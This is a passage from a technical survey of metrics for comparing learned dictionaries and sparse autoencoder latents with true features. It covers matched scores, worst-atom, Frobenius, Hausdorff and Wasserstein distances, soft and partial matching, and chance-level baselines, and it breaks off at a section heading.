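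The K-SVD count uses nearest neighbours, so it allows two true atoms to match the same learned atom. This matters little at this threshold, because two true atoms can share a match only if the cosine between them is at least $2 \times 0.99^2 - 1 \approx 0.96$.

### The worst-atom distance

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call two dictionaries column-wise $\varepsilon$-close if, after some reordering and some sign flips, every atom is within $\varepsilon$ of its partner. The smallest such $\varepsilon$ is the worst-atom distance,

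$$d_\infty(A,B) = \min_{\pi,\,\theta}\; \max_i\; \lVert a_i - \theta_i\, b_{\pi(i)} \rVert , \qquad \theta_i \in \{+1,-1\}.$$

Their algorithm links data points that appear to share an atom, finds large clusters of linked points, and estimates one atom from each cluster. They prove that with high probability the estimated dictionary is column-wise $\varepsilon$-close to the true one if the codes are sparse enough and no two true atoms overlap much. Without noise, the number of samples needed grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller adds a fixed number of samples. With noise, it grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

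When $\varepsilon$ is small, the choice of pairing hardly matters. If no two true atoms have an absolute cosine above 0.3, the separation condition requires every true atom to have a latent with a cosine above 0.81, which corresponds to a distance below 0.62. Any theorem with $\varepsilon$ below 0.62 then guarantees that nearest neighbours form the right matching.

When errors are larger, finding the worst-atom distance is a bottleneck assignment problem, where the goal is to find the pairing whose largest distance is as small as possible. One way to solve it is to choose a threshold, keep only the pairs within it, and use augmenting paths to search for a complete matching. If one exists, the threshold can come down, and otherwise it must go up. The answer is one of the $n^2$ pairwise distances, so a binary search over them needs about 20 tests for 1,000 atoms.

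The bottleneck pairing can differ from the one behind the matched score. Suppose the absolute cosines between two true atoms (rows) and two learned atoms (columns) are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matched score uses the pairing with cosines of 1 and 0.6, whose mean is 0.8. The bottleneck rule uses the pairing with two cosines of 0.75, because its minimum is higher. This reduces the worst-atom distance from 0.894 to 0.707 but separates the perfectly matched pair. A bottleneck pairing is thus an even less reliable guide to labelling latents than a Hungarian one.

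### The Frobenius distance

Adding the squared distances of all pairs, instead of taking the largest distance, gives the Frobenius distance after the best signed permutation $Q$:

$$d_F(A,B) = \min_Q \lVert A - BQ \rVert_F .$$

For unit-length atoms, each pair contributes $2 - 2|\cos|$ to the square. Making the total small therefore means making the sum of absolute cosines large, which is what the matched score does. Two dictionaries of $n$ atoms satisfy

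$$\frac{d_F(A,B)}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \mathrm{MCC}(A,B))} .$$

The left-hand side is the relative error that *Efficient Sparse Coding using Hierarchical Riemannian Pursuit* (2021) uses to compare algorithms on dictionaries of 20 atoms. The matched score and this error can each be computed from the other. The score of 0.935 that Nelson and colleagues reported for two AbsTopK runs looks close to perfect but corresponds to a relative error of 0.36. Their score of 0.606 for TopK corresponds to an error of 0.89.

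Spielman and colleagues let the scale of each learned atom vary freely as well:

$$\min_{\Pi,\Lambda} \frac{\lVert \hat A \Lambda \Pi - A \rVert_F}{\lVert A \rVert_F},$$

where $\Pi$ is a permutation and $\Lambda$ a diagonal matrix. Rescaling a learned atom to fit a unit-length true one leaves an error equal to the sine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.9 this is 0.436 instead of 0.447, so the two versions nearly agree for good matches. For perpendicular atoms, the error is 1 instead of 1.414.

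They used this error to compare algorithms on random square dictionaries of 10 to 60 atoms. As the number of active atoms rose, their own method switched abruptly from almost exact recovery to failure. Two competitors, online dictionary learning and a Newton method for source separation, were less accurate, but even where they failed, their solutions were not completely wrong. A worst-atom distance would probably have hidden this partial success.

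A distance is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning for Measure-Valued Data via Linearized Optimal Transport* (2026), the true atoms represent five handwritten digits. After matching, the learned atoms had an error of 0.0174, well above the typical error in reconstructing a data point, and they only weakly resembled digits. Yet the data item nearest to each of the five learned atoms showed the matched digit, as did 24 of the 25 nearest items overall.

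### Average and worst case

Two learned dictionaries can differ from a true dictionary of 1,000 perpendicular atoms in different ways. In the first, 999 latents match their atoms exactly and the last is perpendicular to every true atom. In the second, every latent has a cosine of 0.98 with its atom.

| Dictionary | Matched score | Relative Frobenius error | Worst-atom distance | K-SVD count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
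| One atom lost | 0.999 | 0.045 | 1.414 | 999 |
| All atoms slightly off | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first dictionary scores better on the averages and the K-SVD count, while the second scores better on the worst-atom distance. An average is suitable for judging how well a typical feature is recovered. The worst-atom distance is more useful to someone who needs one particular feature and doesn't know in advance which latent might have failed, because it bounds the error for every atom.

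An average can provide that guarantee only when it is almost perfect. The two distances satisfy

$$\frac{d_F}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; d_\infty \;\le\; d_F ,$$

since the largest error is at least the root mean square and at most the root of the whole sum. To be sure that all 1,000 atoms are within 0.141 of their partners, one would need a matched score of at least 0.99999. Even at 0.999, up to 10% of the atoms could have a cosine below 0.99.

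The last few atoms can also take an algorithm the most work to find. *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (Bai, Jiang and Sun, 2019) recovers a dictionary of perpendicular atoms by running subgradient descent repeatedly from random starting points. Each successful run finds one atom, which an earlier run may already have found. The paper's theorem requires on the order of $n \log n$ starts to recover every atom within $\varepsilon$, up to order and sign. If every run succeeded and all 1,000 atoms were equally likely, finding 99% of them would take about 4,600 runs, and finding all of them would take about 7,500 on average.

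The worst-atom distance is usually too strict to be informative for sparse autoencoders. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, every run left at least one of the 256 planted features without a latent at cosine 0.90, so the worst-atom distance was above 0.447 each time. You could not use it to tell a run that missed one feature from a run that missed a hundred. The number of features matched above a stated threshold, or a low percentile of the matched cosines, describes the weaker matches without depending entirely on a single atom.

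### Which of these are metrics

A metric is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent objects, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from $A$ to $C$ is at most the distance from $A$ to $B$ plus the distance from $B$ to $C$. If two training runs have each been compared with the true dictionary, the triangle inequality limits how far apart the runs can be.

Both $d_\infty$ and $d_F$ obey it. Let $Q_1$ be the best signed permutation for comparing $A$ with $B$, and $Q_2$ the best for comparing $B$ with $C$. Their product $Q_2Q_1$ is also a signed permutation, though perhaps not the best one for comparing $A$ with $C$, so

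$$d(A,C) \le \lVert A - CQ_2Q_1 \rVert \le \lVert A - BQ_1 \rVert + \lVert (B - CQ_2)\,Q_1 \rVert = d(A,B) + d(B,C).$$

The last step works because reordering columns and flipping their signs changes neither the largest column length nor the sum of squares, though free rescaling does change them. Spielman and colleagues' error measure uses the squared lengths of the true atoms as weights, so swapping the two dictionaries can change the result unless all atoms have equal length.

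One minus the matched score is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. If three dictionaries each have a single atom, at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the distance between the first and last is $1 - \cos 20° = 0.060$, but each is only 0.015 from the middle one. The K-SVD criterion has a similar problem because it is not transitive. It counts atoms at 0 and 8 degrees as the same, and atoms at 8 and 16 degrees as the same, but not atoms at 0 and 16 degrees.

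Taking the square root repairs the matched score, because $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{MCC})}$ is the relative Frobenius distance. For two runs with the same number of latents as there are true features, this gives

$$\sqrt{1 - \text{PW-MCC}} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - \text{GT-MCC}_1} + \sqrt{1 - \text{GT-MCC}_2} .$$

If two runs each have a GT-MCC of 0.95, their PW-MCC is at least 0.80. This bound does not apply to Song and colleagues' autoencoders with 160 latents for 80 features, whose PW-MCC was 0.77 at the same GT-MCC.

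Some published "distances" are closer to maximum-similarity scores. Soh (2020), in *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning*, averages the squared distance from each atom of one dictionary to its nearest atom in the other. For unit-length atoms, this is twice the amount by which the one-way maximum-similarity score falls short of 1. It is not symmetric, and it lets several atoms share a neighbour. In a test with 90 true atoms, all of them shifted copies of three patterns, Soh's method reached a value of about 0.05 from 1,000 data points, while ordinary dictionary learning reached about 0.2. If the learned atoms have unit length, those values mean average cosines of 0.975 and 0.9. (The Hausdorff distance makes one-way comparisons symmetric by taking the worst nearest-neighbour distance in either direction.)

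### Subspace distance

A different way to remove the order of the atoms is to compare only the subspaces they span. Moon, Delouille and colleagues (2015), in *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions. II*, switched from subtracting dictionary matrices, which depends on the order of the atoms, to the Grassmannian projection metric,

$$d_G(A,B) = \lVert P_A - P_B \rVert ,$$

where $P_A$ is the matrix that projects vectors onto the span of $A$, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For subspaces of equal dimension, $d_G$ is the sine of the largest angle between a direction in one subspace and the whole of the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is always 1 when the dimensions differ.

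The table applies it to some of the earlier two-atom faults.

| Learned pair | Matched score | Worst-atom distance | Subspace distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Absorption | 0.854 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Unrelated errors of 45 degrees | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.707 |
| Duplication | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1 |

The subspace distance is zero for the rotated dictionary, although neither of its atoms corresponds to a feature. The Amari index had its worst value for that dictionary and a perfect value for the dictionary with unrelated errors. The matched score and the worst-atom distance are each the same for both dictionaries. Reporting the subspace distance alongside either of these two measures would show whether the learned atoms are wrong directions in the right plane.

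Like the worst-atom distance, this metric can depend on a single bad direction. For one class of sunspot, Moon and colleagues repeatedly drew two disjoint random sets of 6,679 image patches and learned a dictionary from each. The average distance between the two dictionaries was 0.50 with five perpendicular atoms and 0.02 with six. They concluded that six atoms were enough to represent the patches.

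The metric is useless for comparing whole sparse autoencoders, because any two overcomplete dictionaries that span the activation space are at distance 0. It could still compare small groups of latents, such as those matched to features that share a plane. But twenty slightly inaccurate latents would generally span more than two dimensions, which would put them at the maximum distance from that plane. One would first have to fit a plane to the latents and then compare the two planes.

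## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

A signed permutation can align two dictionaries only if they have the same number of atoms. Sparse autoencoders rarely have as many latents as there are true features, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. A score that compares dictionaries of different sizes therefore needs a rule for unmatched atoms.

### Averaging over the smaller dictionary

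The matched score, as Song and colleagues define it, ignores the directions left over. With $n$ true features, $p$ latents and a total absolute cosine of $t$ over the best one-to-one matching, it is

$$M = \frac{t}{\min(n,p)} .$$

If there are more latents than features, adding another latent cannot lower the score, because the old matching is still available. A dictionary that contains every true feature plus 10,000 random directions has a score of 1.

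If there are fewer latents than features, missed features do not lower the score. A dictionary with a single latent that perfectly matches one of 1,000 features scores 1. Deleting latents can even raise the score. If 250 of 500 latents match their features exactly and the other 250 have a cosine of 0.5 with theirs, the score is 0.75. Deleting the 250 poor latents raises it to 1, although the dictionary then represents less.

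In a plot of $M$ against dictionary width, $M$ therefore changes from an average over latents to an average over features as the width rises past the number of features.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found a related problem when comparing the neurons of two networks by their responses to the same stimuli. If networks $X$ and $Y$ each have three neurons, with those of $X$ uncorrelated with those of $Y$, and network $Z$ has all six, the one-to-one score is 1 for $X$ and $Z$ and for $Y$ and $Z$, but 0 for $X$ and $Y$. Nearest-neighbour scores from the smaller network to the larger behave the same way. Likewise, two narrow autoencoders could each match a wide one perfectly while sharing no features. By contrast, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes the freedom to leave units of the larger system unmatched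 as useful when sizes differ.

Even when the number of latents equals the number of planted features, the latents can be unevenly distributed among the features. Song and colleagues divide the planted features into groups and compare the number of latents devoted to each group with the number of features in it. The same autoencoder can have too many latents for frequent features and too few for rare ones.

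### Other denominators and the Hausdorff distance

Take two perpendicular true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and three latents. The first two latents both equal $f_1$, and the third is $0.8f_2 + 0.6u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to both features. The absolute cosines are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best matching has a total of $t = 1.8$, so $M = 0.9$, the same as without the duplicate.

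Dividing by the larger size gives $t/\max(n,p) = 0.6$. This counts every unmatched direction as zero, so the score cannot reach 1 when the sizes differ. If there are 16,384 true features, a dictionary of 4,096 latents scores only 0.25 even if every latent is a different true feature.

One can also fix the denominator in advance. Dividing by the number of features, $t/n$, counts each missed feature as zero and gives 0.9 here. Dividing by the number of latents, $t/p$, counts each surplus latent as zero and gives 0.6. These are matched versions of recall and precision, and $M$ always equals the larger of the two. Their harmonic mean, $2t/(n+p)$, is 0.72.

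The two maximum-similarity scores, by contrast, are $R = 0.9$ and $C = 0.933$, and the duplicate lowers neither. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, in *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment*, discuss a distance by Skretting and Engan that combines the two directions by averaging nearest-neighbour angles over all $n+p$ atoms. This distance is 14.7 degrees in the example. They note that it violates the triangle inequality when sizes differ. For instance, the dictionaries $\{f_1\}$ and $\{f_2\}$ are 90 degrees apart, but each is only 30 degrees from $\{f_1, f_2\}$. They consider it a metric at equal sizes, up to the signs of the atoms, but it can still violate the triangle inequality when a dictionary contains duplicates. The dictionaries $\{f_1,f_1\}$ and $\{f_2,f_2\}$ are 90 degrees apart, but each is only 22.5 degrees from $\{f_1,f_2\}$.

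If $d(a,b) = \sqrt{2(1-|\cos(a,b)|)}$ is the distance between two atoms with sign ignored, the Hausdorff distance (the worst nearest-neighbour distance in either direction) is

$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Bigl\{\, \max_i \min_j d(a_i,b_j),\; \max_j \min_i d(a_i,b_j) \Bigr\}.$$

It obeys the triangle inequality for dictionaries of any size. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.632$, the distance between $f_2$ and the third latent.

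The table adds two cases. In the first, a latent perpendicular to everything else replaces the duplicate. In the second, a single latent that exactly matches one feature is compared with 1,000 perpendicular features.

| Score | Duplicate latent | Irrelevant latent | One latent, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t/\min(n,p)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $t/\max(n,p)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| $2t/(n+p)$ | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
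| $R$ (true to learned) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| $C$ (learned to true) | 0.933 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.632 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The Hausdorff distance responds to missing features and to irrelevant latents, but it ignores duplicates. Like the worst-atom distance, it depends on a single worst case. The matched scores treat a duplicate and an irrelevant latent alike. Reporting $t/n$ and $t/p$ along with both sizes is probably clearest, since a reader can compute every other matched score in the table from these values.

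### A matching that can divide mass

Optimal transport treats each dictionary as a cloud of points, each carrying some mass, and looks for the cheapest way to move one cloud onto the other. Give each feature mass $1/n$ and each latent mass $1/p$, so that both clouds have a total mass of 1. A transport plan $T$ states how much mass $T_{ij}$ goes from feature $i$ to latent $j$. Its entries are non-negative, its rows sum to $1/n$, and its columns sum to $1/p$. Khosla and Williams define the soft matching score as the best average similarity that such a plan can reach. With absolute cosines $c_{ij}$ in place of their signed correlations, it is

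$$S = \max_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij} .$$

In the example, each feature has mass 1/2 and each latent can take 1/3. An optimal plan is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/6 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first feature fills the first latent, and the rest of its mass goes to the duplicate. The second feature fills the third latent, and its remaining 1/6 must go to the duplicate at a cosine of 0. The score is $1/3 + 1/6 + 0.8/3 \approx 0.767$. Replacing the duplicate with the irrelevant latent lowers the score to 0.6, so soft matching separates two cases that the one-to-one scores in the table do not. A single latent that exactly matches one of 1,000 mutually perpendicular features scores 0.001. In the example with six neurons, $Z$ scores 0.5 against both $X$ and $Y$.

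Minimising the average squared distance instead of maximising the average cosine gives the same plan. The root of that minimum is the 2-Wasserstein distance,

$$d_W(A,B) = \sqrt{\min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(a_i,b_j)^2} = \sqrt{2(1-S)} ,$$

which is 0.683 in the example. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality for all sizes. Ehler and Okoudjou (2011), in *Probabilistic frames*, proposed a Wasserstein distance for frames, which are finite sets of vectors that span a space, because the usual distance requires equal numbers of vectors. Chen and Schmoll (2025), in *Probabilistic Frames and Wasserstein Distances*, still give this as a key reason for treating frames as distributions of mass.

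Chevallier and colleagues tested a Wasserstein distance on planted data of the same size as in the K-SVD test, with three levels of added noise. At the highest level, the count of atoms recovered with a cosine above 0.99 stayed at zero throughout training. The Wasserstein distance did show progress, and its values were nearly the same at all three levels. They regard this insensitivity to noise as an advantage, but it may also mean that the distance misses real differences in recovery. Their paper also describes a transport plan whose entries are all equal, which would average every pairwise distance and leave nothing to optimise. If the experiments used that plan, it would be unsurprising that the distance barely changed with noise.

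### Equal sizes and Birkhoff's theorem

If both dictionaries have $N$ atoms of equal mass, the option to divide mass brings no benefit. Multiply the plan by $N$, so that every row and column sums to 1. Birkhoff's theorem states that any non-negative matrix of this kind is a weighted average of permutation matrices. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = 0.7\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

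To find such an average for a larger matrix, we first choose a permutation that uses only positive entries, which always exists by a result that goes back to Kőnig. We then subtract the largest multiple of that permutation that leaves no entry negative. This makes at least one more entry zero and keeps all the row and column sums equal, so we can repeat the step until every entry is zero.

The soft matching score is linear in the plan, so an average of permutations has the average of their scores. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so some one-to-one matching scores at least as high as any divided plan. At equal sizes, $S$ is therefore the matched score, and $d_W$ is the Frobenius distance divided by $\sqrt N$. Khosla and Williams report that solving the transport problem takes $O(N^3 \log N)$ time, only slightly more than the Hungarian algorithm's $O(N^3)$.

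### Duplicates and weights

Suppose a dictionary contains $k$ exact copies of $f_1$ and one exact copy of $f_2$. Its soft matching score is

$$S = \frac12 + \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 0.833 for two copies and 0.6 for nine. If it contains equally many copies of both features, the score is 1, because the two clouds are then identical. Soft matching with equal masses therefore penalises uneven duplication, while even duplication costs nothing.

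Unequal masses can remove this penalty. In the running example, giving the two duplicates mass 1/4 each and the third latent mass 1/2 raises the score from 0.767 to 0.9. Ehler and Okoudjou set each vector's mass in proportion to its squared length. They take the vector $(1,0)$ and two vectors of length $\sqrt{1/2}$, one slightly to either side of $(0,1)$. Each of the shorter vectors has half the mass of $(1,0)$, so as the angle between them shrinks to zero, their masses combine and the set converges to the two unit vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

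The length of an autoencoder's atoms is uninformative, so their masses have to be computed from the activations. Chevallier and colleagues suggest using how often each atom occurs or how much it contributes to the signal's energy. Suvorikova and colleagues used the energy contribution to compare trained autoencoders. Duplicates that split a feature's activity then also split its mass, and a latent that never fires has zero mass. However, rare features hardly affect the result, even if they are the ones a researcher most wants to find.

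### Leaving directions unmatched

Both the one-to-one score and soft matching force some pairs together that have little in common. Partial matching fixes the number of pairs in advance and finds the best matching of that size. Penalised matching instead sets a price $\lambda$ and maximises

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M} (c_{ij} - \lambda)$$

over matchings $M$ of any size, so a pair must add more than $\lambda$ to the total to be worth including. The Hungarian algorithm solves this after a small change to the matrix: subtract $\lambda$ from every cosine, replace negative results with zero, and discard any pair that ends up at zero. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) draws the same distinction for transport, between plans that move a preset amount of mass and plans where the objective determines the amount.

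This can correct the mislabelled latent in the three-by-three example that introduced the Hungarian algorithm. The full matching there had a total of 2.52 and paired latent 1 with feature 2, although latent 1 was nearest to feature 1. The best matching with two pairs leaves out feature 2, pairs latent 1 with feature 1, and has a total of 1.93. Allowing a third pair adds only 0.59, so any per-pair penalty above 0.59 rules it out. Running the full matching first and then deleting its weakest pair would have left feature 1 with the wrong latent.

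Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, extend soft matching in this way. The transport plan moves only a fraction $s$ of the mass, and dummy points absorb the rest. In one simulation, the reference population had 100 neurons. Model A had counterparts of all 100 plus 60 noise neurons, and model B had 100 neurons, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching ranked B above A (0.415 against 0.339), while partial matching ranked A above B (0.715 against 0.645).

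The preference for B follows from the masses. Each neuron in A has mass 1/160, so even 100 perfect pairs could account for only 0.625 of the total mass, compared with 0.8 for the 80 pairs in B. Averaging over the smaller population would also have favoured A, because the 60 noise neurons would then not count against it. Kapoor and colleagues call A the correct choice because it shares more signal with the reference, but someone who had to interpret every latent might reasonably prefer B.

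The result depends on $s$, which Kapoor and colleagues choose by plotting the transport cost against the unmatched fraction and finding where the curve bends most sharply. In a simulation with 100 signal neurons in populations of 120 and 190, this gave $s = 90/190$, slightly below $100/190$, the most that 100 pairs could account for. They warn that the method is unreliable when the curve has no clear bend. When they aligned brain recordings from two people, the four largest gains in precision over ordinary soft matching came from pairs of regions where partial matching discarded 24% to 58% of the recording sites. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret without the fraction it covers, and it also violates the triangle inequality.

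### When one-to-one is the wrong requirement

Suppose the list of true features contains a direction for punctuation, but the model also represents commas, full stops and question marks separately. An autoencoder might learn three perpendicular directions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ whose normalised sum, $a = (g_1+g_2+g_3)/\sqrt3$, is the punctuation direction. Each latent has a cosine of only 0.577 with $a$, so the matched score suggests poor recovery, even though $a$ lies exactly in the span of the three latents and they may describe the model better than the list does. In planted data, the experimenter knows whether the finer features exist, and if they don't, the split is a fault of the autoencoder.

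A feature can also be spread over latents that have no separate meaning. If two perpendicular latents always fire together at equal strength and their sum points along the feature's direction $a$, each has a cosine of 0.707 with $a$. Together they reconstruct the feature perfectly. Either latent alone may be enough to detect the feature, but steering the model along $a$ requires both. Song and colleagues argue for one-to-one consistency as a starting point and leave functional and subspace equivalence to future work.

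One response is to compare groups of atoms. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif (2013), in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries for brain recordings in which every atom covers several channels and therefore spans a subspace. They measure the principal angles $\theta_k$ between two subspaces, which are the successive smallest angles between perpendicular directions in each. They use these angles to compute the chordal distance, $\sqrt{\sum_k \sin^2\theta_k}$, then apply a Hausdorff or Wasserstein distance to the collection of subspaces. The chordal distance between $a$ and the span of the two latents is 0, as it should be. However, someone must first decide which latents form a group. The number of principal angles is also the dimension of the smaller subspace, so adding irrelevant latents to the larger group does not increase the distance.

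Another option is to keep the transport plan but score it differently. Khosla and Williams average the similarities of the individual pairs, which gives 0.577 for the punctuation example. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the plan to blend the units of one system, then correlates each blend with its counterpart in the other system. Applied to directions, this method gives the punctuation feature a score of 1, because the equal blend of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ points along $a$.

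### The case for strictness

More flexible comparisons, which match each feature to a linear combination of latents, can succeed even if the autoencoder has learned nothing. In $m$ dimensions, any $m$ linearly independent latents can be combined to give any direction exactly. With $k$ random latents, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and its projection onto their span averages $k/m$. In 768 dimensions, about 622 random latents are therefore enough for a cosine of 0.9 with any feature, and choosing the latents to suit each feature would reduce the number further. Limiting the number of terms makes these maps more informative, and researchers have fitted such sparse maps between trained autoencoders.

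A comparison that allows any linear map also cannot detect a rotation, because it gives the same result before and after it. Khosla and Williams compared image-recognition networks trained from different random starting points and gradually rotated the neuron axes of one network. The soft matching score fell steadily, so individual neurons corresponded better than arbitrary axes would. Kapoor and colleagues found the same decline when they restricted the comparison to the best-matched neurons.

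In a second test, Khosla and Williams compared four networks with human brain activity in three visual pathways. Linear regression ranked all the combinations similarly. Soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers and showed a better fit to the pathway that neuroscientists associate with object recognition. This is weaker evidence than the rotation experiment, because the main argument for the soft-matching result is that it agrees with what neuroscientists already expected.

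Reporting a strict score alongside a flexible one shows how much of the agreement depends on combining latents, if both are on the same scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* treats the activation-based matched score as more conservative than the multiple correlation $R_{\text{lin}}$, which measures how well all the latents together predict a true variable. This is correct if every true variable has a partner, since adding latents to a regression cannot worsen its fit on the same data. But the paper also states that $R_{\text{lin}} \le R_{\text{lin}}^2$, and for values between 0 and 1 the inequality goes the other way. A matched score of 0.9 next to an $R_{\text{lin}}^2$ of 0.81 can mean that combining latents adds nothing, because 0.81 is 0.9 squared.

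## Chance levels and misleading matched scores

Two unrelated dictionaries never have a matched score of zero, because the Hungarian algorithm finds the best available pairing and some pairs will be fairly close by chance. This chance level is negligible in some experiments and about 0.6 in others, so a matched score means little unless it is compared with the score for a random dictionary of the same size.

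### The score of a random dictionary

Let $a$ be a fixed unit vector in $m$ dimensions and $b$ a random one. If we rotate the axes so that $a$ lies along the first one, their cosine is the first coordinate of $b$. The squared coordinates of $b$ sum to 1 and have equal means by symmetry, so the mean squared cosine is $1/m$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.35 in 8.

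A nearest-neighbour search takes the largest of $p$ such cosines, $c_1, \dots, c_p$. Call it $c_{\max}$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[c_{\max}]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda c_{\max}}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda c_j}\right] \;\le\; p\, e^{\lambda^2/2m} .$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. The third holds because a coordinate of a random unit vector has lighter tails than a Gaussian variable with the same variance. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2m\ln p}$ gives

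$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\max}] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{m}} .$$

With absolute cosines, a direction can be close through either itself or its negative, so $2p$ replaces $p$ in the bound. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound rounds to 0.16 with or without absolute values. Doubling the number of directions raises it by 3 or 4%, while halving the dimension raises it by 41%.

In small spaces the bound is too high to be useful. For 16 random directions in 8 dimensions it gives 0.83, but the median absolute cosine for the nearest direction is roughly 0.68. This median follows from the exact density of the cosine in $m$ dimensions, which is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(m-3)/2}$. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has about a 4% chance of an absolute cosine above 0.68, so all 16 fall below 0.68 about half the time. Allowing each direction only one partner lowers the average to roughly 0.6.

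The table gives estimated chance levels for three experiments discussed earlier. These are calculations for independent random directions using absolute cosines, not published measurements. The nearest-neighbour column compares each learned direction with its nearest true direction.

| Dimension | True directions | Random latents | Nearest neighbour | Matched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
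| 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first row has the dimensions of Song and colleagues' small planted experiment, so the baseline for that experiment's scores is 0.6, not zero. The last row is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark at its recommended width, where chance is hardly a concern.

Counts above a threshold have chance levels too. In 8 dimensions, a random dictionary of 16 latents would "recover" about 44% of the features at a threshold of 0.7, 14% at 0.8 and 1.5% at 0.9. In 100 dimensions it would recover essentially none at 0.8. So the 7–9% that Korznikov and colleagues found for three architectures in 100 dimensions is poor recovery, though better than chance.

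### Random baselines in practice

Anyone can measure the chance level by generating random dictionaries and scoring them, which takes no training. Patil and colleagues did this in their study of networks that solve physics equations. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on layers of 128 units, using three random seeds per network, and matched the decoder directions between seeds by signed cosine. The mean matched cosine was between 0.265 and 0.270 for every equation. Two random dictionaries of the same size scored 0.255. (The density above gives about 0.264 for the nearest neighbour, and matching should come out slightly lower, so their figure is about what one would expect.)

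Without the baseline, a score of 0.27 could be mistaken for weak agreement between seeds. One way to include the baseline is to rescale the score $M$ as $(M - M_0)/(1 - M_0)$, where $M_0$ is the chance level, so that chance becomes 0 and perfect recovery stays at 1. Patil and colleagues' scores then become 0.01 to 0.02, and a matched score of 0.8 in the 8-dimensional toy example becomes 0.5.

They also compared where on the equation's space-time grid each latent was active. A latent's activation map correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with that of its best match in another seed, so they concluded that the latents' behaviour reproduces even though their directions do not. But they give a random baseline only for the directions. The activity in these layers has between 2.7 and 5.5 effective dimensions by their measure, and in five dimensions the nearest of 512 random directions already has a cosine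 of about 0.96. This figure is not the chance level for activation maps, which also depend on the encoder and its ReLU, but it suggests that their chance level could be high. I would not put much weight on the map correlations until someone has computed them for random latents.

The same problem can affect directions. A uniformly random dictionary spreads over the whole space, but learned directions may concentrate in part of it. If 16,384 true directions and the latents all lay in the same 100-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, the nearest neighbour would score about 0.40 by chance instead of 0.15. A fairer baseline would draw random directions with the same covariance as the data.

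Random dictionaries can do well on other measures. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with the decoder frozen at random directions. When they replaced a language model's activations with the reconstructions, the model's predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained autoencoder. A "soft-frozen" version, whose decoder vectors could move only a little, closely matched fully trained ReLU autoencoders and sometimes beat them. In tests of how well five latents together predict a concept, the frozen baselines trailed by 3–8%. A frozen random decoder would score at chance against planted features, so good results on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

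### Constructed encoders

A score can also mislead when it is well above chance. To find out when, Joshi and colleagues tested the activation-based version of the score without training any networks, so any misleading result must come from the score rather than from failed training. They drew values for a set of known factors (the true signals) and computed the codes from them with fixed formulas. By default, they used five factors and 1,000 samples and averaged over five seeds.

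They wanted a good score to have four properties:

- It should depend on the encoder alone, not on how strongly the true factors are correlated.
- It should be 1 if the codes capture every factor that varies independently, and less than 1 if any is missing.
- It should not change when an encoder represents the same factors with more codes.
- It should be close to 0 for codes that contain no information about the factors.

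The activation-based matched score has none of these properties, whether it uses Pearson or Spearman correlation. Perfect encoders, whose codes were rescaled copies of the factors, correctly scored about 1 for independent, correlated and redundant factors alike. But some bad encoders also score high.

### Pure noise

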